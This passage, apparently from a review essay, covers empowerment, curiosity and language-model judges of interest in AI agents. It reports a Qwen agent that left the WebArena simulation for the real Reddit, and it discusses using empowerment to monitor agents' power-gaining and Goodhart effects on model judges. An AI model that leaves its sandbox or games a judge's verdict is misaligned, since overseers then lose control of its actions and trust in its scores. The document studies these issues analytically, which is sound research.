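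All these models date from January 2025 or earlier. Even then, o1 used empowerment, so the failure to use it is not a general limit on language models.

### People in Crafter without a goal

Crafter, the game in which Zhang and colleagues tested OMNI, offers a wider choice of activities than an alchemy game, where players can only make new elements. Lidayan and colleagues let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 play Crafter for up to 20 minutes, without showing them a score or giving them a goal. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average and children more than 1,300.

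Lidayan and colleagues measured progress mainly by achievements, such as collecting wood or making a pickaxe. The players did not know these were being counted. The researchers also calculated three quantities from each player's record.

- **Entropy** is high when a player divides the time among many different states.
- **Information gain** gives credit for trying an action in a given state, with less credit each time. The credit after N tries is log(1 + N), so the first try adds 0.69 nats, the second 0.41 and the tenth 0.10. Dividing by the number of actions gives an average.
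- **Empowerment** is the capacity of the channel from the player's next action to the state immediately after it. Lidayan and colleagues added up this value over all states.

A state here combines what the character is facing, what it is carrying and any recent improvement in its health, food, water or energy. Suppose the character faces a tree, where one action yields wood and every other action does nothing. The player can choose between two outcomes, so the state's empowerment is 1 bit.

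Lidayan and colleagues estimated these results from what each player had tried, treating an untried action as if it could lead anywhere. A state where the player has tried nothing adds nothing to the total. They call this total the player's "experienced empowerment" because it covers only the control the player has discovered.

Adults who made more progress scored higher on entropy, information gain and empowerment. Among children, progress correlated with entropy and empowerment but not with information gain. An earlier version of the study had reported no consistent link between progress and information gain for people in general. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that children differ from adults here because they know less about which actions will work. A child can gain a lot of information by trying every action in front of a tree, even though most of them do nothing.

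Empowerment and progress are linked partly because of how empowerment is measured. Making a pickaxe is an achievement, and it also reveals a state in which an action has a distinct result. A player who gets further for any reason, including luck or a wish to beat the game, will therefore discover more empowerment.

### Why empowerment kept rising

Entropy rose quickly at first and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that new states may matter more early in exploration, and learning to influence them may matter more later. They propose combining entropy and empowerment when training agents.

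Much of the difference could come from arithmetic. Suppose a player divides the time equally among N states and each state offers c bits of control. Then

entropy = log₂ N and empowerment = c × N

Going from 50 states to 100 adds 1 bit of entropy but doubles empowerment. If the player keeps discovering states at a constant rate, entropy will flatten and empowerment will rise in a straight line, even if the player's interests never change. The same arithmetic would explain why Lidayan and colleagues also observed empowerment rising more steeply among players with high entropy.

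The proposal may still be good advice for training agents, since an agent can keep learning for longer from a quantity that keeps rising. But the two curves are not evidence that people first seek variety and then switch to seeking control. Dividing total empowerment by the number of states would be a better test, because it would show whether players were finding more control per state or only reaching more states.

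### Estimating empowerment from text

A language-model agent on a website reads long pages of text rather than a list of states, and two pages may describe the same situation in different words. This makes it impractical to count how often one state follows another, as Lidayan and colleagues did.

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, developed a method called EELMA for this setting. It estimates effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actual choices carry about its future. For an action a in state s and a later state s₊, they average

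log [ P(s₊ | s, a) / P(s₊ | s) ]

over the states the agent visits. The top of the fraction is the probability of the later state given the action. The bottom is its probability when the action is unknown. The time between the two states varies at random.

Suppose an agent turns left half the time and right half the time, and left always leads to one room and right to another. Knowing the action raises the probability of the correct room from 1/2 to 1, so the agent's effective empowerment is log₂ 2, or 1 bit. An agent that always took the same action would have zero effective empowerment, however skilled it was, because knowing the action would add no information about the outcome.

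EELMA estimates the ratio in four steps.

1. It samples an observation, the action that followed and a later observation from the agent's record.
2. It converts each text with an embedding model, so that different descriptions of the same situation end up close together.
3. It trains two scores to pick the true later observation out of a batch that also contains observations from other records. One score uses only the current observation, and the other uses the action as well.
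4. It subtracts the first score from the second and averages the result.

This training is called contrastive because the network learns to distinguish the true answer from false ones. The two scores approximate log [ P(s₊ | s) / P(s₊) ] and log [ P(s₊ | s, a) / P(s₊) ]. Subtracting the first from the second cancels P(s₊), the overall probability of the later state, and leaves the log ratio that Song and colleagues need. The cancellation is exact only under ideal conditions, so the estimate can be negative, even though true mutual information is never negative.

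Song and colleagues checked the method on two puzzles simple enough for direct counting. In one, an agent moves around a small grid and pushes boxes. In the other, the Tower of Hanoi, it moves disks between rods without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The rank correlation between EELMA's estimates and the counted values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94 across these tests, so EELMA was good at identifying which states gave an agent more control.

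EELMA was less reliable at measuring how much control an agent had. When the researchers had a language model reword the descriptions of the Tower of Hanoi, EELMA's average estimate fell to 0.025 bits, while the value from the original states was 0.295 bits. Direct counting on the reworded text also gave too low a value, 0.082 bits. In the grid, rewording hardly affected EELMA. Researchers can't check the estimates this way on a real website, because nobody can count all the states.

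### When empowerment goes with success

Song and colleagues hoped that empowerment could measure an agent's general ability without a large set of hand-made tests. In arguing for this, they assume that rewards are spread evenly over possible states, as Ji and colleagues do in their theorem.

In the puzzles, agents that reasoned before acting had more empowerment and completed more tasks. When Song and colleagues removed the instruction to reason, empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi. A longer memory of previous steps raised both empowerment and performance.

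Results on realistic tasks were more mixed. WebArena is a set of simulated websites where agents do tasks such as finding the price range of a printer. On three of its four sites, the rank correlation between empowerment and reward was between 0.83 and 0.94, but each correlation was based on only four models. The relationship was flat on the shopping site, perhaps because those tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on reaching the right page. Across all sixteen pairs of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39.

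The choice of reward also affects how the models compare. Song and colleagues used a discounted reward, which gives less credit when an agent takes more steps. On the simulated Reddit site, o3 had the highest task completion rate (17%, compared with 14% for GPT-4o and 5% for GPT-4o-mini) but the lowest empowerment (0.39 bits, compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o and 0.42 for GPT-4o-mini).

A fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, had fairly high empowerment on the same site but performed poorly. In about 40% of its attempts, it left the simulation and went to outside web addresses, most often the real Reddit. Its actions determined where it ended up, but those places were irrelevant to its task.

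Song and colleagues found a different problem in τ-bench, where agents handle customer service requests by calling software tools. In the airline tasks, larger Qwen models had more empowerment and earned more reward. In the retail tasks, the smaller models had more empowerment. They invented invalid tool calls, and different invalid calls produced different error messages. Because the call predicted the message, EELMA counted the effect as influence.

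Like DIAYN's reward, the empowerment measure counts differences that do not matter, but it still predicted task reward better than simpler measures of variety. Over the six combinations of model and task type in τ-bench, empowerment had a correlation of 0.71 with task reward, while the entropy of visited states had a correlation of −0.71. Six data points are too few to establish how well either measure works in general.

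### Three quantities under one name

The definitions differ enough that the same player could score highly on one and poorly on another.

| Studies | What the researchers measured | What the player has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Brändle and colleagues; Pan and colleagues | How many further elements a choice is likely to open up | Nothing beforehand; every possible pair has a value |
| Lidayan and colleagues | How many different immediate results the player could choose between, summed over states | Try the actions at least once |
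| Song and colleagues | How much the agent's choice of action reveals about a later state | Choose differently on different occasions |

If a player has clay and life but has never combined them, Brändle and colleagues' analysis gives the pair a high value because it makes a human. Under Lidayan and colleagues' method, the pair would add nothing until the player tried it. If the player then made a human at every opportunity and did nothing else, Song and colleagues' quantity would still be zero, because knowing the action would not help predict the future.

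Only the last two quantities are forms of mutual information. Lidayan and colleagues' version is closer to potential empowerment because it takes the maximum over all ways of choosing an action, but it covers only one step ahead and is limited to what the player has tried. Brändle and colleagues' version counts the future possibilities of a single element, whereas the original definition applies to the player's whole situation.

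A finding about one quantity therefore does not carry over to the others. o1's preference for fruitful elements does not imply that it would have high effective empowerment on a website, and a child who finds more and more working actions in Crafter does not necessarily prefer choices with a fruitful future.

### Having control and seeking it

In Crafter, the agents trained with NovelD, an information-based reward for reaching the edge of familiar territory, ended with more empowerment than the children. They gained it as a by-product. Lidayan and colleagues had not rewarded any agent for empowerment because doing so would have taken too much computation.

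Conversely, agents trained with APT, a reward for entropy, scored lower on entropy than the other trained agents. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this was because APT calculated entropy from everything the agent observed, including details of no practical importance, while their own measure used a simplified description of each state.

Pursuing their own goals could also explain people's progress in Crafter. Lidayan and colleagues recorded what players said to themselves, and children who more often stated a goal, such as getting some stones, reached more achievements. This result comes from only ten children, and those who were more engaged may have talked more about their goals. But a child who sets out to get stones will learn what a pickaxe does and gain control of more states without aiming for control. Brändle and colleagues raise a similar possibility for the alchemy game, where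 a player trying to make a solar cell would follow a different path from one trying to make chicken soup.

The clearest case comes from a version of WebArena in which agents had to log in to a shop's administration site. GPT-4o succeeded in 137 of 182 attempts. Entering a valid username or password scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid entries scored about −0.09. Song and colleagues suggest that EELMA could help people monitor when agents gain access to something important.

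Measuring empowerment would be a sensible way to detect that an agent has gained power, but it would not show that the agent wanted power. GPT-4o needed to log in for its assigned task, and its prompt included the address of a page with the passwords. Song and colleagues acknowledge that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent is seeking power. Their agents also had assigned goals throughout, and much of the variety in the agents' actions came from differences in those goals.

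A regression on choices is better evidence that a player seeks empowerment than a total score, because it compares each choice with the player's alternatives. But an element that leads to many others is useful to anyone who wants a large collection, and Pan and colleagues instructed the models to discover new elements. A model that favoured empowerment may therefore only have been following its instructions well.

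An experimenter could separate the two by telling the player that the next attempt is the last and offering two new pairs that are both certain to work. Someone who only wanted a larger collection would have no reason to prefer a human to an alien, since either adds one element. The experimenter would also need to change the recipes, so that the alien sometimes leads to 83 elements and the human to one, and tell the player which version applies. A player who still chose whichever element opened up more possibilities, with no attempts left to use them, would show a preference for control itself.

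## How well language models judge what is interesting

OMNI, OMNI-EPIC and Voyager depend on a language model to judge which tasks are worth attempting. The argument for using a model is that formulas for novelty tend to stop working once an agent is trained to maximise them. Whether a model does better depends on how closely its judgements match people's, and on whether they remain reliable when a system searches for things the model will rate as interesting.

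### The argument from Goodhart's law

Zhang and colleagues proposed OMNI because they expected any formula for interest to be subject to Goodhart's law. Researchers have tried many measures of novelty, diversity and exploration, and agents have often scored well on them without achieving what the researchers wanted. Rewarding novelty can produce superficial variety, and some intrinsic rewards confine an agent to one narrow type of solution.

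People can often recognise an interesting task without being able to say what makes it interesting. Zhang and colleagues quote the American judge Potter Stewart's "I know it when I see it". If a language model has learned some of this sense from human writing, a designer can use its judgement instead of writing down a criterion.

This is a good argument that a short formula will leave something out, but it may also apply to a model's verdict. Goodhart's law applies to any measure that becomes a target, and the verdict is only a measure of what people would find interesting. If a model rates some dull tasks as interesting, a search for tasks it rates highly will tend to find those dull ones. Chenyu Zhou's experiment with school mathematics showed the same effect for verdicts on correctness. Training a model on its own verdicts made its answers more acceptable to the judge but no more accurate.

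The problem is more serious the more strongly a system optimises for the judge's verdict. OMNI barely does this in Crafter, because people wrote the list of tasks in advance and the policy gets no reward for GPT-3's approval. OMNI-EPIC does it a little more, since Claude has to write another task whenever GPT-4o rejects one, but GPT-4o rejected only one task in the run the paper describes in most detail. The problem would be much worse in a system that trained its task setter to produce tasks that the judge approves.

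A proxy can remain useful even when a model is optimised for it. *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models* (2026) scores research proposals by how well they match later research. Graduate students with reviewing experience preferred proposals from a model optimised for this score to those produced by prompting alone. The score depends on what researchers went on to do, which probably makes it harder to exploit than another model's rating.

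### Ratings of mathematical problems

In *A Matter of Interest*, Mishra, Machino and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models and people find the same mathematics problems interesting. They asked 63 people with college mathematics experience to rate problems, mostly contest problems or variants of them, for interest and difficulty on a scale from 0 to 100. Twelve language models rated the same problems.

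The researchers compared average ratings using R², which is 1 if one set of averages perfectly predicts the other and 0 if it doesn't help at all. For interest, R² between the models and people ranged from about 0.48 to 0.78. When the researchers split the people into two groups, R² between the groups was 0.72, so the best models matched people's averages about as well as one group matched the other. But there were only 18 problems, and one of them, "What is 28 + 13?", is easy to identify as dull.

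The models' ratings of interest also tracked their ratings of difficulty much more closely than people's did. The R² between interest and difficulty averaged 0.47 within one person's ratings and was 0.9 or higher for reasoning models. Part of this gap may be noise, since each person rated only ten problems. But a model that treats hard problems as interesting would undervalue an easy problem with a surprising answer, and when choosing tasks for a curriculum it would favour harder tasks over different kinds of task.

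Most models also failed to reflect how much people disagree. Mishra and colleagues measured this with the Wasserstein distance, which METRA also uses and which is lower when two sets of ratings are spread more similarly. The distance between two groups of people was 9.5 points. The distance between people and Mistral 7B, a small model, was 12.4, and for GPT-5 and o3 it was more than 21. Pooling the ratings of o3 and three Mistral models reduced it to about 9. A single judgment of what people find interesting hides a lot of variation, so a curriculum based on it could miss tasks that a minority would find fascinating.

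The most important result for OMNI-EPIC is that models could write problems people enjoyed but were much worse at predicting which ones people would enjoy. Three models wrote 90 problems, the researchers removed the invalid ones, and 30 new participants rated problems from two of the five batches. Each model's problems received an average rating of about 60 out of 100. The best correlation between a model's ratings and people's was 0.34 (R² = 0.11), and even that could have been due to chance. Models that agreed with people about human-written problems were no better than the others at judging model-written ones.

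A weak correlation still makes selection somewhat useful. Suppose a model chooses its favourite of 20 tasks, and that ratings follow a bell curve. On average, the favourite will be 1.87 standard deviations above the mean on the model's own scale. On people's scale it will be

r × 1.87

standard deviations above the mean, where r is the correlation between the two. If r is 0.8, the chosen task is about 1.5 standard deviations better than average in people's eyes. If r is 0.34, it is only about 0.6 better, although the model's score for it is just as high.

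Judging also gets harder when the options are close in quality. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended requests. Model judges followed the average human rating less closely when the responses were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Some of this decline would affect any judge, because leaving out the best and worst responses reduces the variation in the ratings. But the same difficulty arises in a curriculum, where tasks that survive several rounds of selection are likely to be close in quality.

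### How alike models' ideas are

Jiang and colleagues mainly studied whether different models produce the same ideas. They collected 50 responses from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They then compared embeddings of the responses by cosine similarity, on which identical texts score 1. For 79% of requests, responses from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8. Averages between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and two Qwen models wrote identical mottos for a self-help page. If models are this much alike, that is another reason to doubt that GPT-4o's checks on Claude's tasks are independent.

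Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that the original comparison was too easy because it used responses to unrelated requests, which share neither a topic nor a format. They instead compared responses to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief.

| Pairs of responses | Share with similarity above 0.8 |
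|---|---|
| To different requests | about 0.05% |
| To the same request, expressing different ideas | 20% to 32% |
| To the same request, in Jiang and colleagues' results | about 61% |

Much of the similarity therefore comes from answering the same request, but the responses are still more similar than that alone would explain. In their best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time and reported two main clusters of responses, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". When Schaeffer and colleagues had a model label 2,150 responses from that study, the river appeared in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. This contradicts the description of two clusters, but the responses still show little diversity.

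Neither team has a human baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, so the models may only be reflecting a common human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues ran a small pilot to collect human responses, but suspected that language models had written most of them.

They also tested whether prompts could make responses more varied, which is directly relevant to systems that ask a model for something new. All five prompts they tried, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images, increased the spread of the embeddings. With the most effective prompts, the most common idea's share of the responses that could be classified fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of different ideas rose from 3.3 to about 4, a change too small to rule out chance. Asking for originality seems to make a model repeat its most common idea less often, without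 necessarily producing many more ideas. Faldor and colleagues also used embeddings to measure the variety of OMNI-EPIC's tasks, so some of the variety they found may come from how the tasks are described.

### Duplicates, feasibility and later value

A task can be called interesting if it isn't a near-duplicate of one the agent already knows, if the agent can feasibly learn it now, or if it will prove worth having learned. Zhang and colleagues define interesting tasks roughly as those that are worthwhile and sufficiently novel, and OMNI uses learning progress to find the feasible ones. Voyager and OMNI-EPIC leave all three judgements to a language model.

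The evidence supports using a language model to detect near-duplicate tasks. GPT-3's close match with the hand-written oracle in Crafter is mainly evidence of this ability, and GPT-4o makes a similar comparison in OMNI-EPIC's final check. In both cases the model is given the relevant tasks and doesn't need to predict anything.

A language model may also be better than a formula at judging whether two responses express the same idea. Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity was only a modest guide to this. They compared it partly with another language model's labels, so the test assumes that those labels were right. Still, a formula could plausibly overrate the similarity of two metaphors that share a topic and a style.

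Judgements of feasibility are less reliable. GPT-4 gave Voyager the task of making copper swords, which did not exist in the game. *SoundnessBench* (2026) compares models' judgements of research proposals with those of experts. With a standard prompt, Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, identified all the sound proposals but only 5.4% of the unsound ones. With a more aggressive prompt, it identified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones. Soundness is broader than feasibility, but the result shows how much a model's verdict can depend on the wording of the prompt.

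Newer models also have trouble with feasibility when they propose research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) covers more than 90,000 proposals that six models wrote from the literature available in 2025. The models often chose the same tasks and methods as researchers who published in 2026, but rarely the same concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from models marked the models' proposals down most for expected chance of success.

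If a language model misjudges whether an agent in a game can learn a task, the agent can correct the mistake by attempting the task, as Voyager and OMNI-EPIC do. Mistakes about a task's later value are harder to detect, because practice doesn't quickly show that the agent will never use what it learned.

### Experts and models choose between research proposals

Research proposals are a hard test of this last judgement, because their value depends on what they lead to. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models predict which of two AI safety proposals an experienced researcher would prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The final test contained 92 pairs of proposals that a researcher had scored at least two points apart and felt strongly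 confident about.

Other researchers' scores agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. With so few pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about 10 points, so even Fable 5 was barely distinguishable from chance. The other models did no better than chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the strongest on general tests of agents.

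The way Baig and colleagues chose the proposals made the test harder for models. Opus 4.6 had helped select the proposals through several rounds of comparison before any researcher saw them, and this probably removed many of the weaknesses that a model could recognise. The researchers still found large differences in quality among the proposals that remained. This is roughly what one would expect from the reply to Zhang and colleagues, since after repeated selection by a model, the remaining differences in quality are mostly ones that models cannot recognise.

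Some of the models' mistakes looked correctable. Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, although they were instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies that it did worse than chance on the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models' accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 points.

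The researchers often disagreed about which proposals were worthwhile, which is a problem for the idea that people know what is interesting when they see it. It also means that a model cannot learn a shared sense of what is worthwhile from them. Before discussion, they agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% among preferences that a researcher held with strong confidence after discussion, and it reached 77% only in the final set of selected pairs. Recordings of the discussions showed that 17% of disagreements came from misreading a proposal, 23% from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and 21% from giving different weight to importance, tractability and novelty.

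More time might have helped both the researchers and Fable 5. One reader of the LessWrong post about *TASTE* estimated that researchers had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and objected that Fable 5 had written little and could not search the web. The estimate matches the schedule, which gave researchers 150 minutes for every 15 proposals.

Expert preference is also only a proxy for how valuable the research would turn out to be. *TastyBench* instead measures how quickly a paper gathers citations, and found that near-frontier models were quite bad at predicting this from summaries. It suggests that citations may be a flawed measure too. *IdeaTaste* offers some indirect evidence about models' judgment, because their proposals that shared no idea with any human paper got the worst reviews. *IdeaTaste* interprets this as a sign that the models were pursuing weaker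 directions rather than finding opportunities that people had missed, though reviewers may also undervalue unfamiliar ideas.

Models also struggle to judge their own proposals. *rTaste* (2026) describes research agents that each proposed five inexpensive experiments and then picked one. There was no evidence that the chosen experiment was better than the one the agent had written first. A system that uses the same model to invent and select tasks may therefore gain little from the selection.

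Language models have predicted later value much better in games, as in the Craftax curriculum of Pappalardo and colleagues. The researchers named a target in advance, such as placing a furnace, and the game's recipes determine what a furnace requires. No comparable recipe exists for a research proposal or for an open-ended curriculum whose later tasks nobody has chosen.

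## How the systems compare, and whether any of them is curious

The table below compares six systems on the five opening questions. The empowerment-seeker is an agent that maximises potential empowerment. Researchers have so far built such agents mainly for small environments.

| System | What receives the score | What does the scoring | What changes | When the pressure stops | What would remove it |
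|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAYN | Each state a skill reaches | A network that guesses the skill | The policy's weights | When every skill is recognisable | Deleting the reward, though learned skills would stay |
| Empowerment-seeker | Each state | A formula for how much control the agent could have there | Where the agent goes, and its policy if it trains one | When it reaches the best state within range | Deleting the formula and retraining any policy it shaped |
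| Voyager | Each finished attempt; proposed tasks get no score | GPT-4 | The library and the task lists | No built-in limit; the budget ends it | Rewriting the prompt |
| OMNI | Each task on a list | Learning progress and a language model | The policy's weights | When success rates stop changing | Choosing tasks at random |
| SIMA 2 | A video of each attempt | A Gemini model | The agent's weights | No built-in limit while the task setter finds new tasks | Switching off the task setter |
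| Eko | Nothing | No separate judge | Text files | Often at the end of a turn, until a message restarts it | Unknown; deleting the curiosity file did not |

### Which outcomes count

DIAYN and empowerment give every distinguishable outcome the same weight. They need no knowledge of people, so they could train a robot in a place that nobody has written about. A language model weights outcomes unevenly, by what people find useful or interesting, so GPT-4 is more likely to tell Voyager to mine diamonds than to rearrange dirt in a new way. Uneven weights are an advantage if an agent's later tasks will come from people. Ji and colleagues' guarantee for empowerment also fails when the weights are uneven.

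An agent driven by a formula can appear to share human interests when people have built those interests into its environment. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games with surprise, not the game's score, as their only reward. One version still outscored random play in 75% of the games. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks. Each missing brick makes the pattern more complicated, while losing the last life brings back the familiar wall, so the agent learned to keep the ball in play. Burda and colleagues suggest that agents can score well this way because game designers guide players in ways that reward an interest in novelty. In a few games, such as Ice Hockey, the agent did worse than random play.

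SENSEI combines a formula with a model's sense of what is interesting. Sancaktar, Gumbsch and colleagues (2025), in *SENSEI*, had GPT-4 compare pairs of images from an environment and pick the more interesting one. They trained a network to reproduce these choices, so the agent could receive a score for interest without consulting GPT-4 again. The agent also received a reward for uncertainty, measured by how much several predictive networks disagreed about what would happen next. Its total reward was

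interest + β × uncertainty

where β is low in dull places and higher in interesting ones. The agent therefore heads for something interesting and then experiments with it.

SENSEI needed both of its reward terms, uncertainty and interest. In a simulation of a robot arm at a desk, an earlier method that rewarded only uncertainty mostly led the arm to stretch, while SENSEI handled most of the objects more often. In a dungeon game, an agent rewarded only for interest carried a key to a locked chest and then stayed beside it. Standing there with the key already earned a high reward, and opening the chest would have ended the episode.

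### Changing the drive or switching it off

Voyager is the easiest system to redirect. *VoyagerVision* (2025) describes Voyager's curriculum prompt as focused on collecting resources, from wood to diamond. If the prompt asked for as many kinds of food as possible, the same model could start looking for food immediately, using the same skill library.

An engineer can change what DIAYN learns by altering what its second network observes, as Eysenbach and colleagues did when they gave it only the ant's position, but the robot then has to learn new skills. Switching off SIMA 2's task setter would end the agent's search, but any bad habits the reward model had encouraged would remain in the agent's weights. Correcting the reward model's prompt would affect only later training.

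If an empowerment-seeking agent calculates empowerment before every move, deleting the calculation stops the behaviour immediately. If training has instead produced a policy that heads for empowered states, the policy will keep doing so after the calculation is deleted. In OMNI, learning progress and a language model both influence which tasks the agent practises. Without the language model, learning progress still directs practice, and without either, the agent practises tasks at random.

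Eko is the hardest to change because its exploration seems to come mainly from Claude Opus 4.7, not from the prompt. Telling Eko to stand still might suppress the exploration for a while, but it would presumably resume with the next open-ended prompt.

### The noisy-television problem

In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding an agent for surprise, so that it would seek out what it could not yet predict. A common measure of surprise is −log p, where p is the probability the agent's predictive model assigned to what happened.

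This reward fails when something is unpredictable and always will be. Suppose a television switches to one of 1,000 channels at random whenever the agent presses a button. Even a perfect model can give each channel a probability of only 1/1,000, so every press earns log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits, however long the agent watches. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, prove the general rule:

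average surprise = information gained about how the environment works + noise

Learning uses up the first term but leaves the second untouched.

Burda and colleagues implemented this thought experiment in a maze of nine rooms, which the agent had to cross to receive a reward at the goal. The agent never got there until they also rewarded it for surprise, after which it usually learned to reach the goal every time. When they added a television and an action that changed the channel, learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually learned the route.

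Schmidhuber's solution, also from 1991, was to reward improvement in the model's predictions:

reward = log p after learning from the event − log p before

Random channels should earn no reward, because seeing one does not help the model predict the next. OMNI's learning-progress measure follows the same principle but tracks success at tasks rather than at prediction.

Improvement is hard to measure, however. *Curiosity-Critic* (Bhaskara and Wang, 2026) tested several rewards on a grid of 900 cells. Each cell in one half always showed the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half showed a new random pattern on every visit. The table gives the model's average error on the learnable half after 35,000 steps, so lower is better.

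| What the agent received a reward for | Error |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it moved at random) | 2.35 |
| Surprise | 7.11 |
| Improvement after one training step | 2.94 |
| Error above a learned estimate of the noise | 1.86 |
| Error above the true noise | 1.74 |

A model that predicted grey for every pixel would have an error of 7.07, so the agent seeking surprise had learned essentially nothing about the learnable half. Rewarding improvement worked far better but still did worse than random movement, which is a strong method on an open grid. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to how improvement was measured, since the effect of one training step on one pattern is a poor guide to how much remains to learn. Their method trains a second network to estimate the error that training cannot remove, and rewards only the error above that level.

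Hou, An and Du (2025), in *Beyond Noisy-TVs*, still call robust exploration an open problem. They argue that most methods need either strong assumptions about the environment or a lot of data to distinguish noise from what the agent has yet to learn. Another approach is to predict only the features of a scene that the agent can affect, but *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) points out that this fails if the agent can change the TV's channel with a remote control. A drive based on mutual information is less vulnerable here, because if the agent can only press the button or leave it alone, its choice carries at most 1 bit of information about the result, however many channels there are.

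### Five requirements for curiosity

In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026), Amayuelas, Piękos, Schmidhuber and colleagues apply this tradition to language-model agents. They argue that researchers now use "curiosity" for methods that merely vary a model's output, for example by rewarding unusual wording, and that current agents explore by chance. They set five requirements for curiosity.

1. **Predict the environment.** The agent has some component that predicts how its surroundings will respond to its actions. Predicting its own output does not count.
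2. **Update from interaction.** These predictions improve because of what the agent is observing now, and not because of its earlier training or documents it looks up.
3. **Act in order to learn.** The agent chooses actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions.
4. **Retain the improvement.** What it learned remains available after the observations have dropped out of the text the model is reading.
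5. **Choose what to investigate.** The agent decides for itself what is worth predicting.

An agent that meets the first four is curious within a domain people have given it. The fifth applies only to open-ended curiosity. In Amayuelas and colleagues' example, an agent studying a new material could test varied hypotheses in any order and record the failures. A curious agent would instead work out what each hypothesis predicts, run the experiment that best separates them, and use the result to choose the next one.

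Wang and colleagues wrote that a curriculum like Voyager's fosters "curiosity-driven intrinsic motivation", but Amayuelas and colleagues disagree. Voyager stores programs that worked, but no part of it scores predictions about how the game will respond, so it has no signal that could direct it toward actions that would teach it more.

This is a fair description of Voyager's design, though perhaps too strict about the first two requirements. GPT-4's code for an acacia axe implied a prediction that the game has one, and an error message corrected it. The stronger objection, which concerns the third requirement, is that the prompt instructs GPT-4 to propose new and feasible tasks, which often teach the agent something, but not to identify which result is most uncertain. GPT-4 proposed a copper sword because it assumed the game had one, not to find out whether it did.

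### Does learning within the context count?

A language model's predictions can improve while its weights stay fixed, because each new observation is added to its input. Researchers call this in-context learning, and some interpret it as Bayesian inference, in which the model's predictions shift toward the explanation that best fits the evidence. If so, a language-model agent already improves its predictions by interacting with the world.

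Amayuelas and colleagues largely accept this and grant that in-context learning can meet the first two requirements, but argue that it does not meet the next two by itself. Better predictions do not make an agent choose actions for what it would learn from them, and the improvement disappears when the observations leave the context. They add that different prompts or sampling methods cannot solve either problem.

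That last claim goes too far, at least for agents with files. Eko's notes survived hourly resets, and Amayuelas and colleagues concede that a system with a memory could meet the requirements. One could also prompt a model to act in order to learn, by having it list its hypotheses, predict the results of several experiments and choose the most informative one. Amayuelas and colleagues do not test whether models do this well.

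Elmoznino and colleagues tried to supply the missing link by training a separate policy to collect observations that improve a fixed model's in-context predictions. Their proposed reward compares how well the model predicts later events with and without a given observation. On average it equals

information about the rules + information about the next state − a remainder that vanishes over a long run

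The middle term can reward an agent that learns nothing about the environment's rules. Suppose a token moves left or right at random and the model already includes this rule. Seeing the token adds no information about the rule but improves the model's prediction of the token's next position, so the agent earns a reward just for watching. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward built from a finite number of the model's predictions can measure information about the rules exactly in every environment. The problem disappears when the result of each action does not depend on the current state, as in a series of separate experiments. They still recommend this reward as the best available approximation.

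Amayuelas and colleagues cite *WorldLLM* (Levy, Colas and colleagues, 2025) as an example of a design that meets the first four requirements without changing the language model's weights. It uses a small language model to predict events in a text game where water makes seeds grow and animals grow by eating plants. A second copy of the model writes hypotheses about the game, which become part of the first copy's prompt. A separate small network then explores the game and receives a reward for finding events that the current hypotheses predict badly.

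Rewarding surprise worked better than rewarding progress. On a scale where 0 means no better than having no hypotheses and 1 means perfect prediction, predictions about growing plants scored 0.62 with surprise and −0.07 with progress. Rewarding progress scored 0.42 when the researchers measured progress over categories of events they had defined by hand. Surprise had an advantage in this game because the complex events also took longer sentences to describe, which made them harder to predict. The hypotheses were also less general than they appeared. When the researchers changed the game's wording, the hypotheses no longer helped the model predict how anything grew, probably because many quoted particular events instead of stating rules.

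### A formula does not guarantee a pass

DIAYN and OMNI use formulas, but neither clearly meets the requirements.

| Requirement | DIAYN | OMNI in Crafter |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | No; it guesses the skill from the state | Partly; it estimates how often each task succeeds |
| Update from interaction | Its guesses improve, but they concern skills | Yes |
| Act in order to learn | No | Partly; it favours tasks on which success is changing |
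| Retain the improvement | Yes, in its weights | Yes, in its weights and running averages |
| Choose what to investigate | Partly; random numbers come to stand for behaviours | No; people wrote the list |

DIAYN rewards almost the opposite of curiosity, since its reward is highest where the second network is already sure of the skill. An agent trying to learn would visit places where the network was unsure but could improve. An agent that seeks empowerment must predict what its actions would do, so it may meet the first requirement, but it goes where it has the most control, even if it has nothing left to learn there.

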